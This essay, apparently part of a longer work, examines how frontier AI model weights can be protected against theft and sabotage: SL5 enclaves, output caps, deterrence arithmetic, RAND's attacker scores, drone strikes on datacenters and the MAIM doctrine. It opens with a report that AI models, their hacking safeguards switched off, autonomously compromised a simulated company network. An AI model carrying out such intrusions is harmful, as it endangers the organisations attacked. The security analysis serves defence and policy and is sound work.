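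The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) indicates how well AI can now attack computer defences. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, although a setup error had given the model a head start.

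No security team was watching the network, so the test measured delay without any response. Five hours could be plenty of time for defenders who noticed the attack at the start. In an earlier report, the AI Security Institute said that its simulated networks also did not penalize models for setting off alerts, so models had no incentive to avoid detection. The results therefore give no estimate of the probability of interruption at a defended site. They do show that attempts can be cheap enough to repeat many times. An attacker could make a hundred attempts at $50 each for $5,000, whereas a team that fails to get over a fence may not have a second chance.

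A network cap also doesn't slow a thief who carries out a drive. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 1 TB. The doctrine applies to this thief in its original form, with doors, guards and searches at the exits. The device bans at SL4 and the low-capacity discs at SL5 make it harder to carry out much data in one trip.

### Weight Enclaves and secure inference datacenters

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* includes an output cap in its basic design. It puts systems that need direct access to protected weights, such as those that train or run the model, in Weight Enclaves inside a larger network with no outside connections. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that has passed tests and carries an approved digital signature. A physical limit on bandwidth at the enclave's boundary should prevent weight theft even if the other defences fail. The draft doesn't settle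 how low the limit should be.

The restrictions may hamper training most. Developers can spread a training run over several datacenters, but the sites then have to exchange large amounts of data. Under the draft, any transfer above the limit must travel on encrypted physical media, which may make this kind of training infeasible. One speculative example in the draft has sites synchronising once a day by delivering drives. Researchers also couldn't run new code on the weights without testing and approval.

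The low limit makes more sense for the customer the task force mainly has in mind, an AI company close to automating its own research. Such a company would get more value from using its models internally than from selling access to them, so fewer outputs would have to leave. AI models could run their experiments elsewhere in the closed network, outside the enclaves.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that run finished models. The design divides the computer system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which physically let data through in only one direction. A diode on the incoming side can let questions in without giving malicious software a way to send data back. The answers still have to get out, so the outgoing side needs its own controls. Engineers would include only the features the task requires and use mathematical proofs to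 check critical components.

These facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. A model in one would not suit customers who want it to browse the web or use new tools every month. RAND therefore recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says that operators can build them now with proven technology. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The newer proposal is narrower, since a developer would still have to protect the weights during training.

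## Deterrence and attacks by states

Deterrence, the doctrine's fourth function, works on the decision to attack. Deterrence by denial persuades would-be attackers that they will probably fail. Deterrence by punishment persuades them that the victim's side will identify them and hurt them for it. An attacker who weighs costs against benefits goes ahead if

pV > C + qL

where p is the chance of success, V the value of the prize, C the cost of the attack, q the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, and L the loss the attacker then suffers. Denial lowers p, and punishment raises q or L.

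Suppose that a model's weights are worth $200 million to a thief, and that a $10 million attack has a 30% chance of success. The attack looks attractive because its expected gain is $60 million, which is $50 million more than it costs. Defenders could deter it through denial alone by cutting the chance of success below 5%, or through punishment alone by imposing an expected loss of more than $50 million. If the victim identifies half of all attackers, the penalty has to exceed $100 million, but if the victim identifies only one in twenty, it has to exceed $1 billion. Anonymity therefore makes punishment a much weaker deterrent but does not affect denial.

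The attacker acts on a belief about p, which may be wrong. A hidden sensor can stop a burglar but can't deter one who doesn't know about it, so a developer that keeps its defences secret gives up some deterrence.

Sandia's designers left deterrence out of their calculations because nobody can measure it. If a site has gone ten years without an attack, its defences may have deterred dozens of attackers, or nobody may have wanted to attack it. Adding credit for deterrence by denial, which means discouraging attackers by making an attack likely to fail, would also count the same defences twice, since the probabilities of interruption and neutralisation already include them.

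### Hired burglars, armed raids and soldiers

RAND asked experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method of stealing weights. The table shows RAND's scores for three physical methods and, for comparison, two digital ones.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct physical access, such as a burglary or a false identity | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
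| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Seizure of the site by soldiers (military takeover) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a score of 5 means more than 80%. The scores assume that the target is an average technology company with SL1 security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. The scores are rough averages, and the experts disagreed much more about physical attacks than about ordinary hacking.

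The scores also account for the attacker's willingness to go ahead, given the costs and risks, so they already reflect some deterrence. RAND writes that a military takeover is "not too difficult" for a state, whose soldiers train for much harder targets, but gives even the most capable states only a 20–40% chance. The retaliation RAND expects presumably explains much of the gap. If so, the danger could rise sharply in a crisis even if the site's defences stayed the same.

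The threat of punishment deters a state least when it hires someone else to break in. RAND warns that if a site is easy to enter, a capable adversary can hire local criminals anonymously and run almost no risk. The threat of prison deters the criminals, who may ask for a higher fee, but a state can afford it. Intruders may not need to carry anything out. At Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, attackers posing as overnight janitors installed devices that recorded keystrokes, as part of an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. The owner has to rely on denial against hired intruders, and the ordinary timing test applies whoever is paying them.

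An armed break-in is easier to trace. It takes trained and well-equipped people, who are more likely to have visible links to their employer, and the employer will not want them arrested. These risks should discourage a state, but they did not deter the robbers in RAND's example, a break-in at a data facility in Chicago. The robbers incapacitated the guard and took server equipment worth thousands of dollars. It was the facility's fourth break-in in two years. They seem to have wanted hardware to sell, which is easier to find than the particular machines that hold a model's weights.

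RAND's examples of military takeover show two situations in which the threat of retaliation deters little. On the day of Myanmar's coup in 2021, the army sent soldiers into datacenters across the country and held at gunpoint the employees who resisted. The attackers were taking over the state that would otherwise have punished them. Russia was already at war with Ukraine and under sanctions when it seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022, so the seizure added little to the punishment it faced. A government at peace has more to lose by sending troops into a foreign datacenter.

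If attackers openly assault a datacenter to steal model weights, the owner can see them coming and destroy the decryption keys, whereas a nuclear plant can't erase its uranium. Destroying the keys takes seconds, so delaying the attackers even briefly may be enough, provided that someone has the authority to order it and can do so from outside the building.

Digital theft carries much less risk of punishment than a physical raid. RAND cites a report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and states send armed teams to raid foreign companies far less often. To punish a digital thief, the victim must notice the copying, work out who did it and tell a government that is willing to act. A victim may not tell a government even after completing the first two steps. According to IAPS, after a significant breach in 2023, OpenAI judged that the attacker was acting alone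 and didn't notify the authorities.

### Sabotage from the air

RAND's security levels deal only with theft. A saboteur who wants to destroy a datacenter doesn't need to find, copy or escape with the weights, and one using a drone or missile doesn't need to enter the building. The fence, door and server cage in the worked example would not slow such an attack, and output caps, exit searches and encryption would not help either.

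The timing test still applies, but with different sensors and responders. If radar picks up a drone 30 kilometres away flying at 180 kilometres an hour, the defenders have ten minutes to shoot it down or jam it. Site guards with rifles are unlikely to manage that, and private companies don't usually operate air defences.

A developer that keeps a copy of the weights at a second site still has its model if it loses the first site, although it can't copy the chips and power equipment. But RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways that thieves reach weights, so the backup needs the same protection as the original. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets different building rules for companies worried only about theft and those also worried about sabotage.

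On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three datacenters belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Iran was firing drones and missiles at Gulf states in retaliation for the American and Israeli strikes that killed its supreme leader (Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, 2026). Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power to equipment. The outages affected banking and payments (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). Amazon expected the recovery to be "prolonged" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

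Amazon divides each region into availability zones, which are separate groups of datacenters meant to keep one failure from spreading. The strikes took two of the three zones in the Emirates offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Zones protect well against fires and power cuts, which seldom affect two zones at once, but an enemy can choose to hit two on the same day. A backup in another country is therefore safer than one in another zone of the same region.

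About a month later, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta among their possible targets. Reports of another strike on Amazon's Bahrain site followed a day later (Verdict, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). Amazon was already helping customers move to other regions. Iran also threatened a $30 billion Stargate datacenter in the Emirates, part of OpenAI's building programme, but that strike never came, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Fear of retaliation, air defences or a change of plan may have prevented it. Because any of these would have led to the same outcome, an engineer can't credit it to deterrence.

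### Who defends against a state

American nuclear law separates the operator's duty from the government's. Under the federal regulation 10 CFR 50.13, an applicant for a reactor licence doesn't have to design against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, adopted the rule in 1967 during a dispute over a Florida plant that an objector wanted protected against an attack from Cuba. The Commission reasoned that defending the country was the job of its armed forces and security agencies. Reactor operators still have to defeat the attackers in the design basis threat, which is meant to be one that a private guard force can handle.

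SL5 begins roughly where that duty ends, because it is meant to defend against states. RAND assigns defences against an attack to the lowest security level at which the matching attackers score above 1. This places defences against a military takeover at SL5, but SL5's "multiple armed guards" could not hold off an army. RAND acknowledges that a developer would probably need help from the national security community to put all the SL5 measures in place.

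The division of responsibility used for nuclear plants doesn't fully suit AI companies, though. An army can deter an invasion without knowing anything about the inside of a reactor, but it can't stop a foreign intelligence service from copying a file through a company's own network, and such thefts happen in peacetime. A law that didn't require AI companies to defend against foreign states would exempt them from defending against the most important threat.

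One economic argument for government help is that a developer bears only part of the harm from a theft. Nevo, who led RAND's work on model weights, adds in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. The paper proposes that the US government start with small pilot sites that run finished models, then build full-scale SL5 datacenters for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them, as at the national laboratories. The Defense Department would handle physical security, and the intelligence agencies would handle counterintelligence. Every quarter, government teams would attack important AI systems, using unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and trickery in ways that commercial testers can't fully imitate.

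Unlike companies, governments can shoot down aircraft, retaliate against other states and search secret records when they vet staff. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough. The task force behind the standard wants lasting cooperation between the government and frontier developers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

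The best argument against making governments responsible for this protection is their own security record. IAPS points out that foreign actors frequently breach high-security government systems, and the protesters at Y-12 walked up to one of the most expensively guarded buildings in the United States. Public funding would also relieve companies of a cost that their own products create. Government ownership might give officials control over the most capable models, with few outsiders able to see how they use it. A datacenter under military guard may also look more like a military target, but Iran threatened technology companies even though they were civilian.

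These objections are strongest against government ownership and weakest against government response. A company can measure how long its doors delay an intruder, limit its network bandwidth and run drills, and it knows its systems better than any ministry does. But it can't defend its airspace or punish a foreign state. A reasonable division would leave detection and delay mainly to the company, with government testers checking the results, and make the government responsible for responding to armed attacks above a stated size. The two would have to agree on that size in advance and practise the handover, because guards facing an armed team at the fence won't know who sent it.

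### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats the vulnerability of datacenters as a source of stability. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A state that built it first might dominate all the others or lose control of it, and rivals could regard either outcome as a threat to their survival. They would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every state expects this, none has much reason to race for sole control. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

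The sabotage could start with spying and covert interference in training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks on power or cooling and finally to strikes on datacenters. To keep escalation under control, the paper recommends that states make its steps clear to each other and build datacenters away from cities. It also recommends keeping weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, so it does not object to locks, guards and output caps as such, only to defences strong enough to keep out a rival state.

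A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and the attack is hard to miss. Under MAIM, by contrast, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, so it has to know how close the rival is. Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on how hard this is to know. Satellites can find a large datacenter, but they can't show whether the researchers inside have found a much better training method. A state that guesses wrong may strike a harmless project or wait too long.

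*Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (Wildeford, 2025) is another reply. The Iranian strikes offer some evidence for both sides. Cheap drones put expensive buildings out of action, as MAIM requires, but Amazon could move customers to other regions. A developer with copies of its weights and spare chips elsewhere might lose months rather than the whole project. Iran was also already at war when it struck, whereas a state at peace that bombed a datacenter in a nuclear-armed country would risk starting a war, so its rival might doubt the threat. Supporters of MAIM can answer that a modest chance of sabotage may be enough to discourage a project costing many billions of dollars, and that the alternative is an unrestrained race.

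SL5 makes the observability problem worse, because a developer that shuts out every foreign spy also hides its progress, and a frightened rival may then prefer to strike early. Inspectors could ease the problem by counting chips and checking the size of training runs without seeing the weights, but the rival governments would first have to agree to let them in.
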